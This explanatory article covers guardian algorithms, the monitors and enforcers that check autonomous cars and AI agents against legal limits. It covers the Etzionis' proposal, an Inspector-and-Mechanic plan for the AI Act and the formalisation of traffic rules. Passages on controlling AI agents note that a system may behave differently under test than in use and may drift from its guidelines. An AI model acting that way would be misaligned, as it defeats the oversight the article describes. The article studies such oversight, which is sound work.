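# Guardian algorithms that enforce regulation on autonomous systems

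## What a guardian algorithm is and why it was proposed

A guardian algorithm is a program that monitors an autonomous system, compares its behaviour with regulatory limits, and blocks, corrects or reports whatever falls outside them. The monitored system may be a self-driving car, a trading program or an AI agent (a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools). The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed such programs in 2016 under the name "AI Guardians". Researchers have since built narrow versions for simulated cars. In 2026, two computer scientists at Cambridge published a plan for a much broader one that would keep AI systems in line with AI regulation as a whole.

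In an automated car, for example, one program, called the operational system, plans the path and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. A second program, the guardian, monitors the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, checks both against the limits, and can overrule the operational system. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, reports that many planners now include a monitor that tests each planned path against a formula such as "always stay within speed limit". If the path fails, the system rejects it or a safety supervisor intervenes, in some designs by applying the emergency brake.

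*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, tested in software. A car follows another that travels at a steady 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. The car's controller is faulty and keeps ordering it to accelerate, so without a guardian the gap eventually shrinks below the limit. A second program, called an enforcer, is then placed between the controller and the vehicle. At one second, it holds back an order to accelerate until the gap has opened to 100 metres. At nine seconds, it cancels another. Shortly before eleven seconds, with the cars about 70 metres apart, it inserts an order to slow down that the controller never gave, and the gap stays above 10 metres. Commands came one second apart, and the enforcer took under 5 milliseconds on average to respond to each, though this was on an ordinary computer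 and not in a real car.

### The working parts

A rule must be written in a form that a machine can test before a guardian can apply it. A regulatory parameter is a single limit in that form, such as a maximum speed or order size. The specification is the complete machine-checkable statement of the rules that a guardian applies, and it can contain much more than the parameter. Sarwar and colleagues' specification also divides the distance behind the leading car into zones and lists the commands permitted in each, which is why their enforcer acts long before the gap shrinks to 10 metres.

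A guardian observes the operational system through a trace, the recorded sequence of the system's states or actions up to a given moment. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal study of when people are justified in relying on an AI system, states that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base its decision only on information that it observes. So a guardian can cancel the car's acceleration but not another driver's lane change, and it cannot allow for a lorry that the sensors missed.

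The guardian computes a verdict from the trace and the specification. It can err by letting a violation through (a missed breach) or by treating a lawful action as a violation (a false alarm). Some rules are easier to judge than others. The 10-metre rule is a safety property, which means that an observer can recognise every violation at some definite point in the trace and that nothing later can undo it. Once the gap has closed to 10 metres, the car has broken the rule, even if it then drops back.

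The intervention is the guardian's response to a breach. It can warn, block the action, alter it, hand control to a fallback (a simpler behaviour judged safe in advance), or stop the system. Computer scientists call it runtime verification when a monitor only observes and reports, and runtime enforcement when it also changes what the system does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common layout for switching to a fallback, the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance primary controller that engineers may not have been able to verify fully, a backup controller that they have verified, and a monitor that triggers the switch to the backup when a violation is imminent.

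Unlike the cruise-control demonstration, a guardian that enforces regulation also needs to keep a record. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes that financial firms use monitors to throttle or quarantine an AI model that crosses preset bounds. The monitors write every intervention to a log that nobody can alter, so that the firm's risk staff and outside regulators can reconstruct what happened. Finally, people have authority over the guardian. They choose the rules and answer for the results, and some of them may hold an override, which lets them set aside an intervention or switch the guardian off.

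A guardian algorithm can be separate from the system it monitors. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) adds two checking modules to Apollo, an open-source driving system, treating Apollo's planning and control as black boxes and leaving its own modules unchanged. The new modules compare each planned path with a formal version of Chinese traffic law and repair the path if a violation looks likely. The researchers tested them in simulated scenarios in which Apollo was known to break the law. At the best setting, the share of runs that obeyed one speed-limit rule rose by 44 percentage points. The researchers assumed that the car's sensor data was accurate.

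### The Etzionis' proposal

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, an opinion piece for computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, the Etzionis wrote that workers have supervisors, businesses have accountants and schoolteachers have principals, but AI had no similar layer of oversight. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, a longer law journal article, proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which drive the car or grade the loan, and oversight programs, which review the operational ones and keep their decisions within the law. UW CSE, Oren Etzioni's department at the University of Washington, announced the opinion piece in August 2016 under the title *We need “AI guardians” that adhere to human law and values*.

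They gave three reasons why programs, and not people alone, should oversee operational systems. These systems keep learning after launch, so they may stray from their programmers' guidelines, and no person could follow the changes in real time. The systems are also opaque, sometimes because a company wants secrecy and sometimes because even their makers cannot understand what they have learned. Finally, they make many choices on their own.

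The evidence for the first reason was thin. The Etzionis feared that self-driving cars would notice human drivers speeding and copy them. But the BBC report they cite is headlined "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit", which suggests that engineers chose the speeding rather than that the cars learned it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a restatement published the following year in Issues in Science and Technology, added the Tesla that was going nine miles an hour over the limit when it crashed in Florida in 2016, again without showing that the car had learned to speed. A guardian that checks the speed limit would apply in both cases, whatever the cause. But the Etzionis sometimes say the guardian checks against the law and sometimes against the programmers' guidelines, and if the programmers chose to let the car speed, only a check against the law would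 detect it.

Their example of autonomy was automatic emergency braking, and they noted that drivers complained of false alarms and dangerous sudden stops. The example is odd because emergency braking is itself very close to a guardian. Sun and colleagues class it as a blunt form of runtime enforcement, so the complaints are also evidence about guardians.

The proposal gives guardians several roles. An interrogator works out afterwards why a system acted as it did. In the Etzionis' thought experiment, a bank forbids its lending program to use race or any stand-in for race, such as a zip code, but the program still refuses black applicants whose credit scores match those of white applicants it accepts. A court would want to know whether the programmers built that in or the program found a stand-in by itself. An auditor reviews a set of decisions, for instance to check whether financial-planning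 software steers customers towards products its developers have a stake in. A monitor runs while the car is driving and keeps checking speed and distance. An enforcer acts on breaches. For example, if a military contractor ignores repeated warnings about hacking, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance. The Etzionis also imagined ethics bots, which would infer a user's moral preferences from past behaviour and apply them to, say, the user's investments, but these serve personal values rather than enforce regulation.

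Only the monitor and the enforcer are guardians in the strict sense, because the interrogator and the auditor examine what a system has already done. The interrogator's task is also much harder than the monitor's. A monitor can check a speed limit by comparing two numbers, but an interrogator has to recover intent from a program that, according to the Etzionis, keeps no list of the steps it took. They do not explain how a second program would do that.

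How sophisticated a guardian must be depends on its job. In Communications of the ACM, the Etzionis compared a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects, but is reliable and lets a person trip it in an emergency. Aircraft offer a precedent. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. Such a monitor can be trusted if engineers isolate it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. In *Keeping AI Legal*, however, Etzioni and Etzioni wrote that guardians will need to become smarter as operational programs improve. A simple guardian is enough to enforce a speed limit or a limit on order size, where the test stays the same however capable the system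 becomes, but not to find out why a bank's program refused a loan.

They wanted light controls because they thought operational systems need room to learn and strong guardians would inhibit innovation. They argued that passengers should be able to override a car's program in most circumstances, and that free societies do not try to enforce every law in full. They admitted to having "no new answer" to the question of who will guard the guardians. They proposed an off switch on every operational and oversight program, with the people who build and use the technology as the final authority. In 2017 they added that unreliable guardians would lose customers, as poor auditors do, and that a third layer of programs could oversee the second, though this leaves open who would oversee the third.

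The Etzionis' immediate request was for research to formalise laws, build collections of legal and ethical dilemmas from which programs could learn the desired outcome, and design systems that people can safely interrupt. A guardian that learned from such examples would be open to their own complaint about opacity. In *Eyes on AI*, a reply to the 2017 article published in Issues in Science and Technology, a scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale also objected that the Etzionis had created the false impression that AI would require very little regulation. The scholar agreed that governance would rely more and more on engineering, but argued that it would also need an enforcement regime to make sure industry followed the standards.

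*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) discusses the proposal as "algorithms watching algorithms", alongside human auditors who feed test cases to an algorithm and study its output. Rahwan's own example of a guardian measures in real time how much bias a news filter causes and raises an alarm above a certain threshold. His reply to opacity is more practical than the Etzionis'. He argues that society regulates people by observing their conduct, not their neural circuitry, and can regulate algorithms the same way. Setting the threshold is a harder problem, because somebody has to settle trade-offs, such as between the safety of passengers and that of pedestrians, before any program can check that a car respects them.

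### Marino and Lane's Inspector and Mechanic

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) apply the idea to laws about AI itself. Their main example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. To enforce rules like these, a guardian has to do more than watch what a system does. It also has to examine datasets, models, code and documents and correct any problems in them. Marino and Lane divide that work between two functions.

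The Inspector diagnoses non-compliance. The information it uses must be comprehensive, covering every aspect of the system that bears on the law. This includes the system's intended use, which determines which of the Act's rules apply, and whether it is open source, which may exempt it. The information must also be current, since data even a fraction of a second old raises the risk of error. Finally, it must be attestable. When training data or models come from outside suppliers, someone has to be able to verify the facts about them, sometimes without access to the data itself. Marino and Lane acknowledge that such remote verification is an open problem.

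The paper treats a missed breach as the most serious error, because the Mechanic then makes no repair and harm or penalties may follow. It calls this error a "false positive", since a positive finding by the Inspector is a finding of compliance; other papers use the term for a false alarm. False alarms also matter, because they lead to needless repairs that could push a compliant system out of compliance. The paper therefore puts high precision first (few of the Inspector's findings of compliance are wrong) and high recall second (the Inspector recognises most compliant systems as compliant). It sets no numerical target for either. The Inspector should identify the provision breached and the item at fault, such as a dataset with more errors than Article 10 of the Act allows, rather than give only a verdict or an overall score.

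The Mechanic would make the repair, using a program that chooses among a set of tools. For biased outputs, it might use machine unlearning, which removes the influence of selected training data from a model. For poor accuracy, it might obtain better data and retrain the model. For leaks of personal data, it might retrain with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its training data. The Mechanic has to account for side effects, since unlearning can reduce a model's accuracy along with its bias. The repaired system should be ready to deploy without a human tester, because waiting for one would lose the speed that justifies the scheme.

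The Inspector and the Mechanic work in a loop. The Inspector runs on a schedule and passes any breach to the Mechanic for repair, then checks again, until it finds nothing wrong. If the loop never ends, an overarching program may pause the AI system. The loop's weakness is that any breach the Inspector misses goes unrepaired. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or a regulator could own the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic, which would provide an outside check. But they also note that an outsider may have too little access to give the Mechanic a usable diagnosis.

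### Is computed compliance inevitable?

Marino and Lane claim that this kind of compliance is inevitable. They argue that AI regulation is broad and expensive to satisfy, and that AI systems are becoming too large and complicated for people to assess. The systems also change so often, they say, that an assessment is out of date as soon as it is finished. They conclude that human-led compliance will fail and that developers will have little choice but to hand the task to algorithms.

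The point about constant change is the strongest, and some practitioners report the same problem. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, financial technology engineer Rahul Chandel describes a messaging platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, while every new algorithm waited weeks for legal review. The point about cost rests on estimates. One puts compliance with the AI Act at up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and another puts it at up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both figures are maximums, and the first dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law. They suggest that manual compliance is expensive, but not that it is impossible. The point about complexity is partly a forecast about systems with hundreds of agents.

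Even if all three hold, the conclusion does not follow, because people's failure to keep up does not prove that algorithms can. Marino and Lane have to assume that a program can compute compliance, and they concede that true grey areas in the law would jeopardise the "value and viability" of their approach. They also have to assume that the repairs exist, though they acknowledge that some do not, because parts of the Act depend on unsolved problems in explainability, human oversight and security. They do not discuss other ways the collision could end: legislators could simplify the rules, developers could update their systems less often, and many developers could simply fail to comply. People and software could also share the work, since, as Marino and Lane point out, an Inspector would be useful to human repairers even without a Mechanic.

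The proposal is a blueprint and includes no working Inspector, Mechanic or loop. Existing tools, such as language models that read technical documentation and test suites that probe a model or a dataset, do parts of the Inspector's job, but nobody has combined them. The benchmark for measuring progress is also only a proposal. It would consist of complete snapshots of AI systems, labeled by human experts. To run parts of it, testers would need an Inspector and a Mechanic already known to be robust, but the benchmark is supposed to help researchers build these.

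*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026) likewise finds that methods for correcting undesired performance in autonomous AI systems are still being researched and are not yet available for firms to install. It also argues that regulated firms cannot rely on policies for reviewing an AI system's decisions alone, and must use technical controls to restrict what the system can do. Both points favour the narrower kind of guardian, which stops an action at a known limit and leaves people to repair the underlying system.

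### Trained-in rules and periodic audits

Developers also train AI systems to follow rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. In Constitutional AI, training draws on a written list of principles. Both methods change what a model tends to do, whereas a guardian checks its actions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that training cannot guarantee that a policy holds, and that a guarantee requires a boundary through which every action must pass, including each database entry and message. The guarantee covers only the policy as written, so a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. Training can at least influence what a system does in situations that no rule covers.

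Guardian algorithms vary in how separate they are from the systems they check. The monitors in *The Agentic Regulator* run in the same software environment as the model they check, which lets them act within milliseconds. Chandel wants governance to be entirely inside the system. A reader objected in a comment under his essay that this abolishes the separation of powers, much like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and software would only execute them, but that doesn't settle who controls the checking software. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* uses the market term "guardian agents" for any AI that monitors other AI, a wider category that includes security and filtering as well as legal limits.

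Audits differ from guardians in timing and in power. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which is operational and works in advance or in real time, from oversight, and find that policy debates often confuse the two. In their terms, a guardian that can block an action is a form of control, although the Etzionis called theirs an oversight system. An audit or certification test happens at intervals, and the system may change in between, so the Etzionis concluded that certifying a learning car once before its release is not enough. Rahwan added that a system may behave differently in a test than in use, as when some cars passed emissions tests but polluted on the road, and he called for continuous monitoring under real conditions. Audits can also find problems that a guardian can miss. The discrimination at the Etzionis' imaginary bank shows only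 when someone compares many applicants, so a guardian that judged each refusal separately could allow them all.

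## Turning a legal rule into a condition a machine can check

Section 4(1) of the StVO, the German road traffic regulations, generally requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. A human driver can follow this rule without knowing any numbers, but a guardian needs a required gap to compare with the measured one, and the rule specifies neither a distance nor a way to calculate it.

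Somebody therefore has to complete the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) divides this work into two parts, following earlier research by Rizaldi and colleagues. Codification turns the rule into a logical statement, such as "always keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead". Concretisation defines "safe distance" in terms that a program can compute from speeds and positions. Codifying this rule takes one line, and most of the difficulty and discretion lies in concretising it.

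### The safe-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, is one widely discussed way to make a legal rule precise enough for a machine to check. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for everything that other road users might do could never drive anywhere. Drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, which RSS expresses as numbers.

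For two cars in one lane, the assumed worst case runs as follows. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up in the meantime. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the cars still do not collide:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

- d is the safe distance, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
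- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b₁ is the least braking that the rear car will apply after the response time.
- b₂ is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the required gap because the front car keeps moving forward as it brakes.

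Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 metres before it brakes. It is then travelling at 26 m/s and needs another 84.5 metres to stop, for a total of 97.25 metres. The front car stops in about 39 metres. The difference, about 58 metres, is the safe distance.

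RSS also defines a "proper response" for a car whose gap has become too small. During the response time it may accelerate by no more than a, and after that it must brake at b₁ or harder for as long as the gap remains unsafe. If it stops with the gap still unsafe, it must not set off again. A guardian could use the formula as its test and this response as its intervention. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b₂ and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to check the collision proof for cars driving in line, and derives monitors from the same model. Such a proof rules out mistakes in the mathematics but does not establish that 4 m/s² is the right figure for a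 real car on a wet road.

### Who chooses the numbers

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized a set of German motorway rules for automated cars. Their safe-distance formula is the same as the RSS formula, except that it assumes the rear car does not accelerate during the response time. They tested it with a response time of 0.3 seconds and both cars braking at roughly 1 g. The table compares the safe distances for different parameter values when both cars travel at 25 m/s.

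| Case | Response time | Acceleration during response | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| Slower response | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78 m |
| Stronger braking by the rear car | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | no limit | 97 m |
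| Test values of Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | none | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 9 m |

Every row uses the same speed and the same statute, but the longest distance is more than ten times the shortest. The instant stop matters because section 4(1) covers a vehicle that "suddenly slows down or stops", and a lorry that hits a bridge pillar stops almost at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption that the car ahead could stop instantly. It would require a driver to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

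The choice also affects how much traffic a road can carry. If every car in a lane were five metres long, travelled at 25 m/s and kept exactly the required gap, a 30-metre gap would allow about 2,600 cars an hour to pass, a 58-metre gap about 1,400 and a 78-metre gap about 1,100. Someone has to decide how much road capacity to give up for protection against an unusually hard stop, and the statute does not settle this. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about RSS as a whole. The model permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and the boundary between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

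Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the values, because those values determine what every driver may assume about other road users. They would allow different values for human and robotic drivers, and for wet or icy roads. If no regulator sets the values, the developer does, and it has a commercial reason to prefer cars that do not hold up traffic. The developer's choice would not bind a court. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they do not derive from national law. A judge could therefore find that a car followed too closely even if it always kept the RSS distance.

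### A stop sign in temporal logic

The safe-distance formula tests one moment at a time. Other traffic rules concern the order and duration of events. For example, a driver must stop at a stop sign before entering the junction. Researchers usually write these rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

A monitor that uses temporal logic works on the trace. For each recorded state, a program first checks yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the car is standing still or a stop line is just ahead. Temporal operators then combine the results across time. G, for "globally", means a condition holds at every state from now on. F means it holds at some later state, X means it holds at the next state, and O, for "once", means it held at some earlier state. U, for "until", means one condition holds until another does.

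Linear temporal logic deals only with order, so it can require a car to stop before it crosses a line but cannot specify for how long. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals. In that notation, G[0, 3 s] means "at every state for the next three seconds". Maierhofer and colleagues use it to write the stop-sign rule, which in slightly simplified form is:

G ( crossing the line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light ⇒ O ( G[0, 3 s] ( line just ahead ∧ standing still ) ) )

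The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if … then". In words, whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign and no working traffic light controls the junction, it must have already stood still for three seconds with the line just ahead of it.

Three cars approach the line. The first stops half a metre before it, waits four seconds and drives on. When the car crosses the line, the "if" part of the rule becomes true, and the monitor searches the trace for a three-second standstill and finds one. The second car rolls across at walking pace, so the monitor finds no standstill and reports a breach. The third stops for ten seconds, but with its front wheels over the line. The monitor reports a breach here too, because the line was never just ahead of the car while it stood still.

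The sign requires a driver to stop and give way, but not for a set time. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the formula's numbers themselves. They set the wait at three seconds, treated the line as just ahead if it was less than a metre away, and counted any speed up to 0.1 m/s as standing still. A driver who halts for one second, sees an empty road and moves off has arguably obeyed the sign, but the monitor would report a breach, which in a guardian is a false alarm.

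The operator O also causes a problem because it has no time limit here. If the trace covered a whole journey, a proper stop at the first stop sign would satisfy the formula at every later one, and the guardian would miss any later breaches. A lawyer who checked only the English version of the rule would have no reason to notice this. The researchers avoid the problem by assuming that each trace contains only one junction, and note that a real car could frequently update the stretch of road being evaluated.

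The researchers ran the rule on recordings from two junctions, and about 90 per cent of vehicles complied. This figure overstates compliance because most of the vehicles never reached the stop sign. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so those vehicles counted as compliant. Most of the vehicles that broke the rule rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it.

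### Exceptions and conflicts

A statute often states a rule in one place and its exceptions in several others. Esterle and colleagues divide each rule into a premise that defines when the rule applies and a conclusion that defines what the driver must then do. They search the law for exceptions and add each one to the premise as a condition that must be false.

The StVO permits overtaking only on the left, with exceptions for lanes that diverge from the main carriageway, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and many roads in built-up areas. A machine-checkable version of the rule needs a premise that excludes all these exceptions. Its conclusion then forbids the car from being behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. No official figure defines dense traffic for an automated car, so the researchers counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within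 20 metres.

The StVO does not define overtaking either. Rizaldi and colleagues had treated it as a manoeuvre in which a car changes lane, passes and returns to its original lane. German courts have held that passing alone is enough, and Esterle and colleagues followed the courts. Under the first definition, a guardian would not flag a car that passed on the right while staying in its lane. The StVO also requires the overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster, and a court had set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues had no other figure, so they used it for cars as well.

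The safe-distance rule needs an exception for when another car cuts in, because the gap may suddenly become too small through no fault of the driver behind. Maierhofer and colleagues require a car to always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in within the last three seconds. This gives the driver behind time to restore the distance. The three-second limit is again the researchers' own figure.

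Before writing any formula, they also restate each rule in precise ordinary language, drawing on the statute, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. This safeguard suits guardians well because lawyers can check the restated rule without having to read logic. But someone still has to check that the formula matches the restated rule, as the stop-sign example shows.

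Sometimes the law itself is inconsistent. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues found that the StVO does not make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two contradict each other, and they called for future regulations to clarify the point. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes searching for such conflicts by turning each rule into a timed automaton (a diagram of states and permitted steps, with clocks attached) and then combining the automata to identify rules that might clash. Even if nobody built a guardian, lawmakers could use this method to find contradictions before they affect drivers.

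Researchers also test their formulas on recordings of human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds. About 63 per cent kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed rule, and only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. At a German merging point, Esterle and colleagues found that drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8 per cent of the time, and that roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. Either many people break the law or the formulas are stricter than the law, and it is impossible to tell which from the recordings alone.

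Esterle and colleagues used their recordings to correct errors in their definitions, and they suggest that a violation rate near 100 per cent probably means the formula is wrong. This is a sensible test for gross errors, but if developers kept adjusting a specification until most drivers passed, they would end up enforcing common habits instead of the law.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

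A speed limit seems easy to turn into a condition a machine can check, since the law supplies the number. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested that assumption in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", which Hartzog and Conti presented at a robotics and law conference at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). *Strict-ish liability*, a commentary on the experiment, explains that such a law looks like an easy case because speeding is a strict liability offence, so a court needs proof only of the act, not of what the offender knew or intended.

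The researchers fitted a car with a sensor and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. They gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers, each of whom independently wrote a program to issue tickets. One group had to apply the letter of the law, another had to apply its intent, and a third received a software specification that had passed legal review.

The programs differed on almost everything that the speed limit did not settle. The number of tickets they issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. With a reading every second, a program that issued a ticket for each one would produce 300 tickets for five minutes of continuous speeding, while a program that treated the whole stretch as one offence would issue a single ticket. A programmer also has to decide whether to allow for sensor error and whether to count briefly exceeding the limit downhill.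 The reviewed specification reduced these differences but did not remove them.

The experiment shows that a number in a statute is only part of a specification. It used one car, one journey and programmers without legal training, so it cannot show how often a professional team would go wrong. The finding matters more for a guardian that issues fines, which has to count offences, than for one that simply stops a car from exceeding the limit, which does not have to count them but still needs a tolerance.

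Legal expertise may not solve the problem either. Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law* describes a later experiment in which experts in law and computer science, alone or in teams, built tools to interpret a statute and advise members of the public whether it applied to them. In the preliminary results, participants again varied considerably in how they understood and encoded the law.

### Open texture

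Legal philosophers expected this trouble long before anyone tried to automate traffic law. H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general rules leave some cases undecided. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation and Policy*, summarise his view that people applying any set of rules will sometimes have to make a further choice. Lawmakers draft a rule with typical cases in mind, and the rule gives a clear answer in this core. In the surrounding penumbra of cases that the lawmakers did not foresee, somebody has to choose, perhaps by considering what the rule is for.

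A car following a lorry on a motorway is a clear case under section 4(1). Suppose instead that two automated lorries travel in convoy with their brakes linked by radio, so that both start braking at the same instant. A few metres might be enough for the second to stop safely, in which case the statute's wording would permit it to follow that closely, but a specification with a fixed half-second response time would forbid it. The formula would still compute correctly, but it was written without this situation in mind.

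The word "reasonable" is harder still, because it doesn't refer to a measurable quantity as a speed limit does. Someone has to weigh the circumstances to decide what is reasonable, and no list of those circumstances is complete. The StVO's ban on impeding traffic by driving too slowly "without good reason" has the same difficulty. Maierhofer and colleagues require a car to stay within 15 m/s of the highest speed that the limit, its vehicle type and its field of view allow, unless a slow vehicle is ahead. This condition accounts for slow traffic and a short view of the road, but not for a damaged tyre, a passenger in pain or an unsecured load. A programmer who added those exceptions would still leave out others.

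Judges deal with this by deciding cases as they arise, and their idea of reasonable care changes over time, whereas a specification changes only when someone edits it. More than a century ago the American legal theorist Roscoe Pound warned that "mechanical jurisprudence", the automatic application of legal rules and concepts, would petrify the law. Micklitz and colleagues agree that precise instructions work less well for standards such as "reasonable" than for rules. Such instructions also work poorly where several norms apply and none clearly takes priority, as with the merging lanes.

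Some regulation is still suitable for a guardian. Micklitz and colleagues point out that much of tax and social security law consists of calculations on data the agency already holds, and that officials applied such rules almost mechanically before they had computers. Numerical limits on trading orders are similar, and data-protection rules can at least be broken down into predicates, such as whether a customer has consented. Even in social security, however, a literal reading of the rule may exclude a claimant who is plainly in need.

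### Narrower rules, official thresholds and human referral

One response is to automate less. Esterle and colleagues cover only dual carriageways and leave out parking, breakdowns, accidents and poor visibility. The intersection rules of Maierhofer and colleagues leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and assume that the car has a clear view of the junction. These exclusions keep the formulas manageable, but they remove many of the situations in which judgement matters most. The guardian must also recognise when the car has left the conditions its rules were written for, so that it doesn't, for example, apply a motorway rule on a street full of cyclists.

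Regulators could also replace vague words with thresholds, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want for the safe distance and as a German court did for trucks that overtake. A published threshold is predictable, applies equally to every manufacturer and comes from someone with authority to set it. But any fixed number will be wrong in some cases. A 58-metre rule, for example, is too strict for the linked lorries and too lenient for a car with worn brakes. This is often acceptable for a guardian, since ordinary speed limits have the same flaw, and a regulator can revise a number much more easily than a manufacturer can write a program that interprets "sufficient".

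Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, doubts that "if … then" rules can be sufficient. He argues that legislators cannot predict every circumstance in which a law will apply, and that developers likewise cannot write rules in advance that guarantee good behaviour from AI. He wants AI systems to learn from legal data how people apply broad standards to new situations. A guardian built this way might recognise the damaged tyre as a good reason for driving slowly, but nobody could check its judgement the way a theorem prover checks the RSS formula.

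The remaining option is to send doubtful cases to a person. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes giving each AI agent a card, which is a machine-readable file of rules. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource and conditions, and gives one of three results: allow, deny or require escalation. An exception to a rule must record who approved it, why and how long it lasts. A bank could allow routine payments, deny payments to sanctioned accounts and refer anything unusual to its staff. Software can check that a card is complete and consistent, for example that its dates are in order and every rule has a permitted result, but not that the card states the law correctly.

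Referring a decision to a person works when the action can wait. A payment can usually be held for an hour, but a car moving at 25 m/s travels 12.5 metres in half a second, so there is no time to consult anyone. A guardian in a car has to act on a threshold and leave people to review the decision afterwards. Referral also needs its own rule, because a program can't escalate an unusual payment until someone has defined "unusual".

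### Translation by language models

Writing specifications by hand is slow. The motorway paper by Maierhofer and colleagues sets out nine rules and the intersection paper five, each with its own definitions and legal research. Language models could speed this up. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* lists two systems from 2024 that use them. TR2MTL translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, while the other system retrieves traffic regulations and reasons about them to make driving decisions. Translation suits a guardian better because people can inspect a formula before any car uses it, and evaluating it on the same trace always gives the same result.

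A translated formula can have correct syntax and still be wrong. With the stop-sign rule, a model might leave out the condition about traffic lights, set no limit on how far back the monitor may look for a stop, or add a waiting time that the law does not contain. A syntax check would miss all three errors. The added waiting time is the most troubling, because it is a policy decision that looks like part of the translation.

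A better test is to run the formula on traces whose correct verdict is already known. Maierhofer and colleagues built such cases by hand for their own rules, including one where a car ignores another's right of way and one where a car runs a red light. A single accuracy score would be harder to interpret, because it requires a correct translation for comparison and experts produce different ones. Rizaldi and colleagues disagreed with Esterle and colleagues about what counts as overtaking, and two published ways of calculating a safe distance can differ by a factor of six. Even if a model reproduced one team's formulas exactly, those formulas could still misstate the law.

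It would be safer to have the model draft only the logical structure and leave the response time, braking rate or waiting period blank for a regulator to fill in. Lawyers could then check the draft in ordinary language, as they did for the motorway rules, and engineers could test it on known cases before a guardian enforced it.

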